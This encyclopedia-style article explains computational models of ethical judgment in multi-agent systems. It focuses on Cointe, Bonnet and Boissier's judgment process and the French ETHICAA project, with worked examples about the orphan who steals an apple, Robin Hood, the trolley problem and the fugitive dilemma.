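# Models of Ethical Judgment of One's Own and Others' Actions in Multi-Agent Systems

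## Agents, values and moral judgment

Some computer programs store explicit moral values, rules and principles, and use them to decide how to act. Models of ethical judgment in multi-agent systems describe how such a program can also use them to judge its own actions and those of other programs. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) proposed the best-known of these models, which uses the same procedure for both, in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*. They developed it because programs that act on their own already work in health care, transport and high-frequency trading, where they deal with programs that other people built on other principles. Research on these models draws on artificial intelligence to explain how a program decides, and on moral philosophy to explain what makes a decision good or right.

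### How an agent decides

*Architectures for Ethical Autonomous Agents* (Bonnet, 2016) uses Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's 1995 definition of an agent as a computer system, situated in some environment, that acts autonomously to reach the goals its designers built it for. "Autonomously" means that it acts on its own goals, perceptions and knowledge, without outside intervention. Share-trading programs and driverless cars are examples. A multi-agent system contains several agents that interact, for instance by sharing resources, exchanging data or carrying out a task together. In an open system, nobody controls which agents join, so an agent may have to deal with unfamiliar agents.

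Bonnet contrasts two ways to build the part of an agent that makes decisions. A Markov decision process uses numbers. The agent computes a policy, which assigns an action to every state, from the probabilities of outcomes and the rewards attached to them. A BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent uses logic. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true about the world, its desires are states of affairs it aims at, and its intentions are the desires it has committed to bringing about. All three are stored data, and the model does not require the program to feel anything.

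The BDI model began as an account of how people decide what to do. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet et al., 2017) traces it to the philosophers Michael Bratman and Daniel Dennett, and describes two activities that an agent must combine. Deliberation settles what to achieve, and means-ends reasoning works out how. For example, at five in the afternoon a woman wants to cook dinner for friends and also wants to swim. She believes that her fridge is empty and that the shop and the pool both close at six. She deliberates and commits to the dinner, because she has no time for both and has already invited her friends. Her desire to cook is now an intention. Means-ends reasoning then gives her a plan to walk to the shop, buy rice and vegetables and be home by six. If she finds the shop shut, her beliefs change, and she must find another plan or drop the intention. Designers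 can set how readily an agent drops an intention. A "fanatical" agent keeps it until it believes it has succeeded, while a "single-minded" agent also gives up if it believes success is impossible.

This cycle does not check whether a plan is morally acceptable. If stealing the rice were quicker than buying it, means-ends reasoning alone would favor theft. Boissier and colleagues cite Helder Coelho and António Carlos da Rocha Costa, who argued in 2009 that moral conduct takes more than the means-ends analysis of the BDI model. The models therefore add two things, named after a distinction in moral philosophy.

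### The good and the right

*Evaluative vs. Deontic Concepts*, an encyclopedia entry, classes "good" as an evaluative concept and "ought" as a deontic one. A theory of the good sets out what is valuable, such as pleasure, knowledge or honesty. A theory of the right sets out what a person should, may or must not do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022), a common view in the mid-twentieth century, attributed to the American philosopher John Rawls, was that moral theory is mainly the study of the good, the right and how they are connected. Cointe and colleagues take the two kinds of theory from a textbook by Mark Timmons, who calls them theories of value and theories of right conduct.

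Consequentialists first decide which states of affairs are valuable in themselves, then count an act as right if it brings about more of that value than the alternatives would. Deontologists give the right priority over the good, holding that some choices are wrong however good their effects because they break a moral norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the difference with a surgeon who has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If killing the healthy patient has no other relevant effects, consequentialism requires it. A typical deontologist forbids it, even if it would prevent several other killings.

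Virtue ethicists begin with character. In Rosalind Hursthouse's well-known version, the right action is whatever a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. The schools can all take account of virtue and consequences, but they differ over which notion is basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of a person who plainly needs help. A utilitarian will point to the gain in well-being, a deontologist to a rule such as "do unto others", and a virtue ethicist to the charity of helping. Because all three help, an onlooker who saw only the help could not tell which ethics motivated it. This is a problem for any program that has to judge agents by watching what they do.

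Cointe and colleagues illustrate the distinction between the good and the right with a starving orphan who takes an apple from a supermarket. They write that stealing can count as immoral by a theory of the good, yet some philosophers find this theft acceptable by a theory of the right. They place moral rules about acts under "the good", which not every philosopher would do. The British philosopher W. D. Ross had explained decades earlier how one can rate an act bad and still approve of it without contradiction.

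Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, separates a prima facie duty from a duty proper. A prima facie duty is a feature of an act that would make it a duty proper if no other morally significant feature were present, whereas a duty proper depends on the whole nature of the act. When someone breaks a promise to relieve another's distress, the act tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise and right because it relieves distress. Ross compares these tendencies to the forces on a physical body, whose actual movement depends on all of them together. The person who rightly breaks the promise still feels compunction, and ought to make it up somehow to the promisee.

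On this account, the orphan's act tends to be wrong because it is theft and right because it saves a starving child. If saving the child weighs more, the theft is right on the whole, but the orphan still owes the shop an apple. Ross offers no formula for this weighing and thinks the best anyone can reach is a considered opinion. He also holds that the duty not to harm is generally more binding than the duty to help, and he doubts that we should in general steal from one person to give alms to another. This counts against a passer-by taking the apple for the orphan. A utilitarian would weigh the child's hunger against the shop's loss and see no further wrong in the theft itself. Someone who treats "do not steal" as a rule without exceptions would condemn the theft.

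In a program, this disagreement is a difference in the principles the agents hold. Bonnet's candidate maxims include one that accepts immoral acts "if you are driven by necessity" and another that always promotes values over goals. Two agents with the same theory of the good, in which stealing is immoral, will act differently if they hold different maxims. The agent with the necessity maxim takes the apple. The agent that puts values first leaves it, because honesty is a value and eating is only a goal.

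Moral judgments depend on facts as much as on maxims. Bonnet models a similar case as a set of conflicting arguments. The ban on stealing attacks the desire to steal, a permission to steal when hungry defends that desire, and the statement "I am not hungry" undercuts the permission. The verdict therefore depends on whether the thief is hungry, which the thief knows but a bystander may not.

### Built-in and explicit ethics

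The most direct way to make a program behave well is to build the ethics in. Engineers write code for each situation the agent may meet to steer it away from misconduct. Cointe and colleagues call this "ethics by design" and mention an armed drone that follows military rules of engagement. Bonnet reproduces one such procedure from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. It checks whether there is authority for lethal force and someone has assumed responsibility, whether the system has identified the target clearly enough, whether the laws of war forbid the attack, and whether the rules of engagement require it. The machine fires only if every check supports an attack, and only after calculating proportionality.

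Cointe and colleagues accept that this can be a direct and safe way to implement rules, but they object that the program contains only the results of general moral concepts, not the concepts themselves. Bonnet adds that such an agent cannot distinguish its ethics from its operating procedures. For example, the software processes a line of code that spares the wounded as the same kind of instruction as one that sends the drone home when fuel runs low.

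Built-in constraints are a poor basis for comparing agents' ethics. Two household robots, for example, might both refuse to hand over their owner's medical records. The first stores privacy as a value, along with a principle that ranks saving a life above it. The second has a line of code that blocks the file. They behave alike on ordinary days, but when an ambulance doctor asks for the records, the first robot hands them over and the second does not. An observer could compare their past refusals for years without discovering this difference, and would find no reason for the block in the second robot's code. Cointe and colleagues argue that the similarity or distance between two ethics cannot be measured unless both are explicitly described.

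Other approaches are partial solutions. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson use programs that infer ethical principles from a large set of cases that experts have judged. This works across many fields, but as with machine learning generally, the program may fit its examples too closely or too loosely and misjudge new cases. Other researchers translate a single philosophical principle into logic, such as Kant's categorical imperative or the doctrine of double effect, which permits some acts that have a bad side effect. This makes the theory of the right fully explicit, but the agent can judge only by that one principle, and the theory of the good is usually just an input. Some cognitive architectures explicitly represent beliefs, desires and even emotions, but none that Cointe and colleagues surveyed in 2016 included explicit reasoning about the ethics of other agents. Bonnet notes that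 explicit reasoning also takes more time than running fixed rules.

An agent may need to make ethical judgments only when it interacts with others. Cointe and colleagues suggest that a medical agent and a human practitioner will cooperate more easily if the agent understands a code of conduct, including what medical secrecy and respect for dignity require. Delegation demands more, because whoever delegates a task also delegates the choice of means, so an agent that will not lie may discover that the negotiator it engaged has lied on its behalf. An agent that punishes another for breaking a rule should be able to tell whether the offender ever accepted that rule, since hypocrisy calls for a different response from disagreement. Boissier and colleagues accordingly hold that an ethically competent agent should represent its own ethics and another agent's, check whether the other agent lives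 up to the ethics it holds, judge those ethics by comparison with its own, and let the result affect its decisions.

### Acts, agents and blame

To judge an act, such as an orphan taking an apple, is to decide whether it is right or wrong by a given set of rules and principles. Judging the agent requires more evidence. Virtue ethicists regard honesty as a settled disposition that includes a person's reasons, so a trader who deals fairly only out of fear of the inspector is not honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it reckless to ascribe a virtue on the basis of one observed action, or even a series of similar ones, especially when the observer does not know the reasons behind them. This warning applies with some force to software agents, because a single line of code may produce the same good act many times.

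A person can fail to do the right act without being to blame. Ross considers someone who does act A because, on partial knowledge, it seems to be their duty, when full knowledge would have shown that act B was. He concludes that act B was the right act, but that the person is not to blame for doing A. Someone can also be to blame even though they did the right thing, if they did it for bad reasons.

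Boissier and colleagues summarize a psychological model of blame by Bertram Malle and co-workers. In this model, an observer detects that someone has violated a norm, then establishes that a particular agent caused the violation, then asks whether the agent did it intentionally. If so, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Selfish or vengeful reasons increase the blame, as does the expectation of further violations, while self-defense or a greater good reduces it. In the orphan's case, there was a theft, and the orphan committed it on purpose. Only the reasons mitigate the blame, so an observer who stops before considering them will blame the orphan too much.

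A program that observes other programs needs a norm and a record of behavior for the first step, and the other agent's beliefs and goals for the later steps. A BDI agent, unlike a person, stores its beliefs and goals in a readable form, but it need not share them. The 2016 model takes a simpler approach and treats behavior as single actions.

### Answer set programming

Cointe and colleagues built their demonstration in answer set programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and a solver finds the conclusions. A rule has the form "head :- body", meaning that the head must hold if everything in the body holds. The solver looks for answer sets, which are collections of facts that satisfy every rule and contain nothing the rules do not support. A program may have one answer set, several or none. The word "not" stands for negation as failure, so "not p" counts as true when the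 program cannot derive p. The orphan example can be written in three lines.

```
steals(orphan).
wrong(X) :- steals(X), not starving(X).
starving(orphan).
```

The first line states a fact. The second line makes a theft wrong unless the program can derive that the thief is starving. Without the third line, the solver derives wrong(orphan), because it assumes the orphan is not starving when it cannot derive otherwise. Adding the third line removes that conclusion. A new premise can never cancel an earlier conclusion in classical logic, but it can here, which suits moral rules that have exceptions.

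The language also has a stronger negation, written with a minus sign. The line "-starving(orphan)" states that the orphan is not starving. Cointe and colleagues use both forms in an example about Robin Hood. An agent can give if the program cannot derive that it is poor ("not poor(A)"), while "-poor(robin_hood)" states as a fact that Robin Hood is not poor. In a program that judges others, the choice between the two sets the burden of proof. If the second line contains "not starving(X)", the program condemns a thief whose hunger nobody has recorded. If it contains "-starving(X)" instead, the program condemns a thief only if it can derive that the thief is not starving.

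## The French ETHICAA project

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier built their 2016 judgment model in the ETHICAA (Ethics and Autonomous Agents) project, which France's National Research Agency funded under grant ANR-13-CORD-0006. ETHICAA's *French National Research Agency Funding* page gives a start date of January 2, 2014 and a duration of 55 months, so the project ended in the summer of 2018. Bonnet, of the GREYC computer science laboratory in Caen, coordinated it.

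ETHICAA had six partners. GREYC and the engineering school Mines Saint-Étienne worked on multi-agent systems. LIP6, a laboratory at Sorbonne University, brought expertise in symbolic reasoning, and the aerospace research center ONERA brought expertise in robotics. A team at the business school of the Institut Mines-Télécom studied the social and ethical consequences of digital technology, and the company Ardans specialized in knowledge management. The mix of disciplines shows in ETHICAA's *Publications* page, which lists both papers on logic programming and a psychoanalytic talk on whether a drone can be courageous.

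Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2014) set out the project's original plan in *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents*. They expected ethical conflicts to arise within one agent, between an agent and the principles of its system, between an agent and a human, and among several agents. They planned to detect these conflicts and manage them by combining several ethical principles, since they thought no single framework was better than the rest. They proposed measuring success by the share of known conflicts the system detects, how far it strays from its goal after handling a conflict, and how highly human experts rate its explanations.

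The team spoke of ethics rather than morality, following a distinction in French usage. Morality in this sense is a set of commands about good and evil that apply to everyone, while an ethics is a particular person's or group's view of how to live. In the project's closing white paper, *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), the team adds that a "value" in a program is a computable simplification and that no machine will itself be moral or ethical. An application built on these models would still need review by an ethics committee.

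Besides the white paper, the team wrote a research roadmap and reports on legal issues, the history of moral philosophy, models for individual agents and the building of ethical collectives. The roadmap, *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015), counted human operators and users as agents because many real systems mix people and programs. The project reported 35 journal articles and conference papers. Bonnet and Catherine Tessier of ONERA co-edited the proceedings of the first workshop on Ethics in the Design of Intelligent Agents (EDIA), held in The Hague on August 30, 2016. Project members presented three papers there. Papers from outside teams included *Ethics in the Design of Automated Vehicles* (Dogan, Chatila and colleagues, 2016).

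### Ethics for agents and for groups

Boissier and colleagues set requirements for both individual agents and groups. An individual agent should be able to represent and judge ethics, and to justify its decisions so that others can judge them. In a group, agents should be able to build a collective ethics, recognize and judge an existing one, judge other agents by it, and arbitrate between it and their own ethics.

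In *De l’intérêt de l’éthique collective pour les systèmes multi-agents*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2015) define a collective ethics as a combination of moral rules and ethical principles that guides the choice of actions, given the group's desires and its members' beliefs and abilities. Under this definition, a group has its own rules and desires, but only its members have beliefs.

Their example is Robin Hood. He and Little John believe that it is wrong to tax or rob the poor, good to give to them, and bad to be rich. Friar Tuck agrees, except that he condemns all theft. The Sheriff of Nottingham's only rule is against theft. Robin and Little John notice how close their ethics are and form the Merry Men to rob the rich, while the sheriff forms the Soldiers to stop them. Tuck finds the Merry Men's ethics close to his own and joins them.

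Tuck now belongs to a band of thieves but believes that theft is wrong. The band could treat his rule as an exception or revise its ethics to include his rules, or he could set his own ethics aside. If neither side gives way, he could limit himself to acts that both ethics allow, such as giving to the poor.

The sheriff may think worse of Tuck once Tuck joins the group, even without seeing him steal. If Tuck only gives to the poor, the sheriff is wrong to judge him by his membership. Such background knowledge can also help a judge. When Little John steals a large sum, he becomes rich, which Robin's rules condemn. But Robin knows that Little John's ethics resemble his own, so he can withhold judgment, expecting the money to reach the poor.

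The 2015 paper contains no algorithm for any of this. Cointe and colleagues leave open how to measure the distance between two ethics, how a group should enforce its own ethics, and when groups should merge or split on ethical grounds. In a longer version, *Éthique collective dans les systèmes multi-agents* (2017), Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier drew on management research to explain why the fit between personal and group ethics matters to people. Breaking one's own ethics risks guilt and breaking the group's risks shame, so life is easier when the two agree.

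The project built only part of the group level. The white paper describes two strands of multi-agent work as begun. In the first, an agent judges others' behavior and uses the result to decide whom to trust and work with. The team tested this on a simulated financial market. The second strand concerns how groups form and uses hedonic games, a branch of game theory in which each agent has preferences over the groups it could join. In the team's version, each agent sets its own conditions for how it takes the others into account. For example, one agent might leave whenever it prefers another group, while another might leave only if this makes nobody in its current group worse off. The team defined when a solution counts as accepted by all the agents, and used the games to characterize three virtues: liberty, altruism and hedonism. Vallée, Bonnet and de Swarte published this work in 2018 as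 *Modélisation de valeurs humaines*.

In both strands, as the white paper describes them, only individual agents have ethics. Neither strand gives the Merry Men a shared code for judging Tuck, or gives Tuck a way to weigh that code against his own. The team mentions agents that adopt their organization's ethics only as a possibility.

### Proving that an agent keeps its rules

Other members studied how a designer can guarantee an agent's conduct before anyone uses it. They used GDT4MAS, a method that Bruno Mermet and Gaële Simon of GREYC had developed for specifying agents and proving their properties. The designer describes an agent's behavior as a tree of goals and subgoals. For instance, to light a room, the agent first walks in, which should trigger a sensor that turns on the lamp. If the sensor fails, the agent uses the switch. Each goal has a formula describing what is true when it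 succeeds and, if it can fail, another describing what is true when it fails. The method generates many small statements in first-order logic from the tree, and an automatic theorem prover checks them. If they all hold, the agent never violates its invariants, the properties that must stay true throughout.

The task was therefore to turn ethics into invariants. A moral rule here states that in a given context, a given variable must take its value from a given set. An ethical rule ranks the moral rules, and the ranking can change with circumstances. If moral rule 1 outranks moral rule 2 and both constrain the variable V, Boissier and colleagues generate a three-part invariant, simplified as follows.

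```
when1 → V ∈ set1
(not when1) and when2 → V ∈ set2
when1 and when2 and (set1 ∩ set2 ≠ ∅) → V ∈ set1 ∩ set2
```

The agent obeys the higher rule whenever that rule applies, follows the lower one when it does not, and satisfies both if any value allows it.

Their first example is a runaway trolley. Rule 1 requires the agent to switch tracks if more people stand on the current track than on the other. Rule 2 forbids switching if anyone stands on the other track. With five people on the current track and one on the other, both rules apply and no action satisfies both, so the agent must switch. With one person on each track, rule 1 does not apply, and the agent does nothing because of rule 2.

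In a second example, agent C must explain to A and B why a meeting date does not suit. One rule requires C to give the true reason, but a higher-priority rule forbids hurting anybody. Of the four possible answers, the first and third would hurt A and the fourth would hurt B. If the second answer is true, C can give it to both. If the first is true, C tells B the truth and lies to A by giving the second or fourth answer. The proof covers only what C tells each of them. If B repeats the true reason to A, A is hurt and also learns that C lied, even though C has satisfied every invariant.

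The published translation handles only two moral rules at a time. More seriously, it needs an exact description of the agent's behavior. The ETHICAA team concluded that certifiers would need access to the code, either under a confidentiality agreement or because the developers publish it. An agent in an open system usually cannot see the code of the unfamiliar agents it meets, so it cannot use this method to decide whether to trust them.

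### Values as tokens

In a third strand, researchers simulated dilemmas with Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram made of places, which can hold tokens, and transitions, which take tokens from some places and put tokens in others. In Boissier and colleagues' models, the places represent states such as "the trolley is on track 2", and the transitions represent decisions and events. Each moral value also has a place with a token in it, and a decision that betrays the value uses up the token.

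In one trolley case, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a bridge, which uses up the token for "Thou shalt not kill". If the agent does nothing, five people die, and the trolley's movement, rather than the agent's decision, removes the token for "Minimize casualties". The net thus distinguishes direct from indirect betrayal of a value. In the other case, the agent can divert the trolley onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. Diverting the trolley uses up no token, because the modelers attached the ban on killing to the act itself and not to its consequences. They point out that a modeler who counted consequences would attach the ban differently, and diverting the trolley would then betray the value. The simulation therefore shows what follows from a moral view the modeler has already chosen.

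In one of the two scenarios with several agents, a failing drone must crash on either an outpost, where the human operator's relatives are, or a small village. The operator and the drone's software each have a token for minimizing civilian casualties, and only the operator has one for sparing relatives. The operator chooses the village and loses the casualties token, while the software chooses the outpost and keeps its own. A separate token marks who has authority over the drone. In the simulated run, the software has authority at first, but the operator takes it back and crashes the drone on the village. Boissier and colleagues hold whoever has authority accountable for the crash, so an agent can betray a value in its reasoning without being accountable for what happens. The model does not determine who should be allowed to take control.

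In the other scenario, assistant A wants to go to the gym at the time C proposes for a meeting, and tells B and C that it has a class. C suggests another time, which B dislikes. A then tells B the truth, and B must either accept the inconvenient time or reveal A's secret, which it does in the simulated run.

### One patient, two models

The team modeled a fourth scenario in two ways. In it, a program monitors a diabetic patient and reports to a physician, and the patient wants to eat something sweet just this once.

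In the Petri net's initial state, the patient is frustrated, the program is monitoring and the physician is asleep. Three tokens stand for the patient's autonomy, the patient's health and the rule against lying. The patient eats the sweets and becomes happy. The program detects this and has three options.

| Program's decision | Values betrayed |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | Health; not lying (the physician is not told) |
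| Warn only the patient | Autonomy; not lying (the physician is not told) |
| Tell only the physician | None |

A warning makes the patient frustrated again. If the patient then eats more sweets, the program can only tell the physician. Telling the physician straight away comes out best, partly because the physician might do nothing and leave the patient happy. Boissier and colleagues question this result, because keeping the report secret from the patient is also a lie by omission. If the rule against lying protected the patient as well, every option would violate some principle.

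Their second model uses formal argumentation, in which a program collects arguments, records which ones attack or support others, and computes a set that it can defend. The six kinds of argument cover facts, plans, desires, norms, the promotion or betrayal of moral values, and the importance of those values. Only a fact can attack a fact, and a norm cannot attack a desire, because the law should not dictate what anyone wants.

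The patient has now eaten a sweet and has asked the program to keep it secret. The program's theories contain the following:

- Eating a sweet endangers the patient's health.
- The program always wants the physician to know the patient's state.
- If the patient's health is in danger, the program must inform the physician.
- Promising secrecy and then informing the physician betrays honesty.
- Informing the physician betrays privacy.
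- Honesty always matters, but privacy matters only when the patient's health is not in danger.

An attack succeeds unless the program ranks the attacked argument above its attacker, and this ranking depends largely on a numerical strength. Each argument has a burden that starts at 1. At every step, the program recalculates it as 1 plus the sum of 1/burden over all the attackers, so attackers that are themselves under heavy attack count for less. An argument's strength is its support score, which is calculated in a similar way, minus its burden. The argument that privacy matters has no supporters, so its support score stays at 1. One unchallenged fact, that the patient's health is in danger, attacks it and raises its burden to 2, so its strength is 1 − 2 = −1.

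The program informs the physician and does not promise secrecy. It can justify this on the grounds that it was designed to inform the physician, and that it accepts a loss of privacy but not dishonesty. This justification rests on the program's built-in desire rather than on the norm, because the duty to inform the physician is missing from the final set of arguments.

If the patient asks for secrecy without having eaten anything, privacy matters too and the program finds three defensible sets. It can promise secrecy and keep quiet, inform the physician and promise nothing, or do neither. Boissier and colleagues read this as a dilemma. The second option is odd, though, because they define informing the physician as saying that the patient's health is in danger, and nothing in this case suggests that it is.

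Both models favor telling the physician after the patient has eaten, but only the argumentation model records this as a betrayal. The Petri net has no token for privacy, so it shows no harm in telling the physician. The argumentation model fits poorly with the white paper, in which the ETHICAA team warns against giving ethical considerations numerical weights that have no objective basis. The team writes that a decision reached that way has no justification except that it scored highest.

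### After the grant

The project aimed to validate its models on real-world scenarios, according to Bonnet's summary for the funder's *CONTINT* program. The white paper describes toy dilemmas and simulated trading, and gives no results for the three measures proposed in 2014. Boissier and colleagues had concluded in April 2017 that none of their models was sufficient alone. They considered the judgment process the most complete model, but it did not model authority, and only the Petri nets dealt with several agents. They wanted to extend the judgment process to cooperation and collective decisions.

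Cointe finished a doctoral thesis on ethical judgment the same year. In August 2018, just after the grant ended, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier presented *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, in which agents form images of one another's ethical behavior.

The white paper also left the problem of speed unsolved, because explicit ethical reasoning is too slow for trading programs that decide in about a millisecond. The ETHICAA team suggested that an agent could discard every option that fails its most important principle, pick one of the rest at random, and repeat this with the next principle for as long as time allows. The team also suggested working out decisions in advance and training a neural network to extend them to unforeseen cases, but warned that hasty generalization works badly in ethics.

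ETHICAA did not work directly on machine learning. Mines Saint-Étienne later took part in a project that did, led from Lyon. According to SyCoSMA's *Ethics.AI* page, that project ran from March 2018 to May 2023. It aimed to build a system that develops its own ethics by interacting with people, whereas ETHICAA's designers had written the values and principles in advance.

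## How an agent judges its own actions

The ethical judgment process starts from the state of the world and ends with the set of actions that are right for the agent to do now. The agent works out what it believes and wants, then which actions it wants to do, which it can do and which are moral. Finally, it uses its ethical principles to reconcile the three. Cointe and colleagues write the process as a tuple, which is an ordered list of parts:

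```
EJP = ⟨AP, EP, GP, RP, O⟩
```

AP, EP, GP and RP are the awareness, evaluation, goodness and rightness processes. O is an ontology, a fixed vocabulary of the moral values, such as generosity, and moral valuations, such as "moral" and "immoral", that an agent's rules may use. All agents share this vocabulary, though each can have its own moral rules, as Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier explain in *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d'un agent BDI* (2017), a longer French account of the model.

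Each process contains one or two functions. The model specifies the inputs and outputs of each function, and the designer decides how to compute the outputs.

| Process | Function | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | SA (situation assessment) | The world W | Beliefs B and desires D |
| Evaluation | DE (desirability) | Desires D, actions A | Desirable actions Ad |
| Evaluation | CE (capability) | Beliefs B, actions A | Feasible actions Ac |
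| Goodness | ME (moral evaluation) | B, D, A, value supports VS, moral rules MR | Moral actions Am |
| Rightness | EE (ethics evaluation) | Ad, Ac, Am, principles P | A verdict on each action by each principle |
| Rightness | J (judgment) | The verdicts, the preference order ≻e | Right actions Ar |

The capability function is CE: 2^B × 2^A → 2^Ac. Here 2^X is the set of all subsets of X, so CE takes a set of beliefs and a set of actions and returns a set of feasible actions.

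An ordinary BDI agent already has awareness and evaluation, and goes straight from the desirable and feasible actions to choosing an intention. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017) insert moral and ethical evaluations just before that choice in their conference slides, *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l'éthique*. If the designer lets the agent choose only from the right actions, it will always act in a way it judges ethical at the time. It may still condemn the same act later if its beliefs or rules have changed.

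### Desirable, feasible and moral

Each action has conditions and consequences. In Cointe and colleagues' Robin Hood program, an agent can give only if it is not poor, and giving makes the recipient rich and the giver poor. An agent can desire actions or states. Robin desires to steal from anyone rich. Prince John desires the state of being rich, so the solver derives that he desires every action that would make him rich, including other people's gifts to him.

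An action can be both desirable and undesirable if the agent wants to do it but does not want its consequences. An action can also be moral without being desirable or feasible, as in the 2017 article's example of saving the world. The model therefore computes moral actions separately instead of filtering the options the agent already has.

The goodness process needs two kinds of knowledge. A value support ⟨⟨a, w⟩, v⟩ states that doing action a in situation w promotes the value v. Cointe and colleagues give these two:

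```
⟨⟨give(α), {belief(poor(α))}⟩, generosity⟩
⟨⟨tell(α, φ), {belief(φ)}⟩, honesty⟩
```

Giving to α is generous if the agent believes that α is poor, and telling α that φ is honest if the agent believes φ. A value can have several supports. For example, honesty might also require the agent to tell α that φ when it believes φ and knows that α believes the opposite, which would rule out lies by omission.

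A moral rule ⟨w, ⟨a, v⟩, m⟩ assigns the valuation m to an action a or a value v in situation w. An underscore marks an element left unspecified.

```
⟨{human(α)}, ⟨kill(α), _⟩, immoral⟩
⟨{liar(α)}, ⟨_, honesty⟩, quite good⟩
```

One moral rule is that killing a human is immoral, and another is that being honest with a liar is quite good. The first rule is about a specific action, while the second is about a value and so covers every action that supports honesty. Two agents can therefore agree on what counts as honest but disagree about whether liars deserve honesty. "Amoral" is also a valuation. In the 2017 article, it means that an action is morally neutral, which differs from having no rule about it.

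The format can express rules from the three main schools of moral philosophy. A virtue ethicist would write general rules about values, such as "being generous is good", and a deontologist would write specific rules about actions, such as the ban on journalists favoring advertisers. For consequentialism, Cointe and colleagues cite the French medical code, which requires doctors to avoid acts likely to discredit the profession, even off duty. This is a weak example because the rule is a professional duty that mentions an effect. Consequentialism requires comparing options, which a rule that rates one act at a time cannot do.

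In the 2017 slides, value supports have a separate place for consequences and a mark for whether the action promotes or betrays the value:

```
⟨any, poor(a), ¬poor(a), generosity, promote⟩
```

The 2016 support for generosity counted only giving, so finding Paul a job would not have been generous. The new support counts any action that takes someone from poor to not poor. This includes finding Paul a job, but not giving him a coin that leaves him as poor as before.

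### Principles and their order

The rightness process determines the right actions from the desirable, feasible and moral ones. An ethical principle is a function that takes an action, together with the agent's beliefs, desires, rules and values, and returns ⊤ (right) or ⊥ (not right). One principle might approve any feasible action that breaks no moral rule. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a 2020 survey, describes the model's principles as checks for violated constraints. That description fits the example above, but other principles in the model approve an action merely because the agent wants to do it.

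Principles can conflict, so the agent also has a preference order over them. P2 ≻e P1 means the agent prefers satisfying P2 to satisfying P1. The 2016 paper allows the order to be partial, so some pairs of principles can be unranked. The 2017 article requires a total order.

The judgment function J then selects the right actions by comparing the verdicts, so whether an action is right depends on the alternatives. The 2017 article gives the example of an orphan who steals an apple. If the orphan gains an honest way to get the apple, stealing it is no longer right, even though the theft is no more immoral than before.

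### The fugitive in the house

Cointe and colleagues work through a case that Benjamin Constant used against Immanuel Kant's ban on lying, which seemed to require telling a murderer where the victim was. A is hiding in B's house. C, who wants to kill A, arrives and asks B where A is, threatening to kill B if B does not cooperate. B knows the answer and can tell the truth, lie or refuse to reply. B's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and B desires to avoid trouble with C.

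B has three principles:

- P1: do an action if it is possible and at least one moral rule or desire motivates it.
- P2: avoid an action if at least one moral rule forbids it.
- P3: satisfy the doctrine of double effect.

Under the doctrine of double effect, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions. The act itself must be good or indifferent. The agent must intend only the good effect. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The reason for allowing the bad effect must be proportionately grave.

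| Action | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | ⊤ | ⊥ | ⊤ |
| Lie | ⊤ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Refuse to answer | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ |

Every action satisfies P1, because a rule or a desire favors each one. Telling the truth fails P2 because it helps a murderer, and lying fails it because lying is forbidden. Refusing satisfies P2 because it breaks neither rule. Cointe and colleagues give the verdicts for P3 without deriving them. Lying presumably fails P3 because the act is bad in itself. It is harder to see why telling the truth passes, unless C's threat to B's life is a grave enough reason to expose A.

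B's order is P3 ≻e P2 ≻e P1. J applies this order lexicographically, comparing the actions on the top principle first and moving to the next principle only for those that tie. Telling the truth and refusing to answer both satisfy P3, but only refusing satisfies P2, so B refuses.

Without the tie-break, J would stop at P3 and return both actions. Cointe and colleagues call this a dilemma, meaning a choice in which a principle cannot determine the best option, given a theory of the good. Philosophers usually add that the agent will regret whichever option it takes, but the program does not represent regret.

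Refusing to answer satisfies all three principles, so it wins under any ranking, and the example therefore tests the ranking less than it appears to. The ranking matters only when there is no tie-break, since putting P2 first would then prevent the dilemma. A harder test would rule out refusing, for example because C will treat silence as an answer. If the other verdicts stay the same, telling the truth does at least as well as lying on every principle and better on P3. B then hands A over to be killed, the outcome Constant objected to.

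### The 2017 version

The 2017 article drops the doctrine of double effect and keeps two principles, ranked P1 ≻e P2. B's rules are now that putting others in danger is immoral and that lying is immoral, and B knows that C will kill B in A's place if B refuses. As before, all three actions satisfy P1 and only refusing satisfies P2, so the tie-break again selects refusing.

Without the tie-break, all three actions would tie on P1. Cointe and colleagues mention a dilemma only between telling the truth and refusing, the pair in the 2016 version. If B cannot stay silent, the remaining two actions have identical verdicts, so the tie-break cannot separate them. Dropping double effect therefore removes the preference for betraying A without replacing it with another preference.

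B's own death counts for little here because the rule against endangering people covers only others. B's survival matters only through the desire to avoid trouble, and desires have no effect under P2. A designer who thinks people have duties to themselves would need another rule.

The wording of a principle can matter as much as its rank. In the 2017 slides, P1 approves an action only if it is both moral by some rule and desirable, whereas the earlier P1 accepted either. Refusing to talk satisfies both of B's rules but not B's desire, so it would fail this stricter P1. B would then refuse to talk and die if P2 came first, but would talk if P1 did. In the latter case, a further principle would have to settle whether B tells the truth.

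### Robin Hood chooses

In the Robin Hood program, agents can give, steal, tax, court or wait. Cointe and colleagues did not implement situation assessment, so they wrote the beliefs directly into the code. Paul is the only poor agent, and Marian is not married. Robin desires to court Marian and to steal from the rich.

For Robin's theory of the good, the program has value supports by which giving is generous and stealing and taxing are not. It combines them with a moral rule:

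```
moral(robin_hood,A,X,B) :- generous(A,X,B), poor(B), action(X).
```

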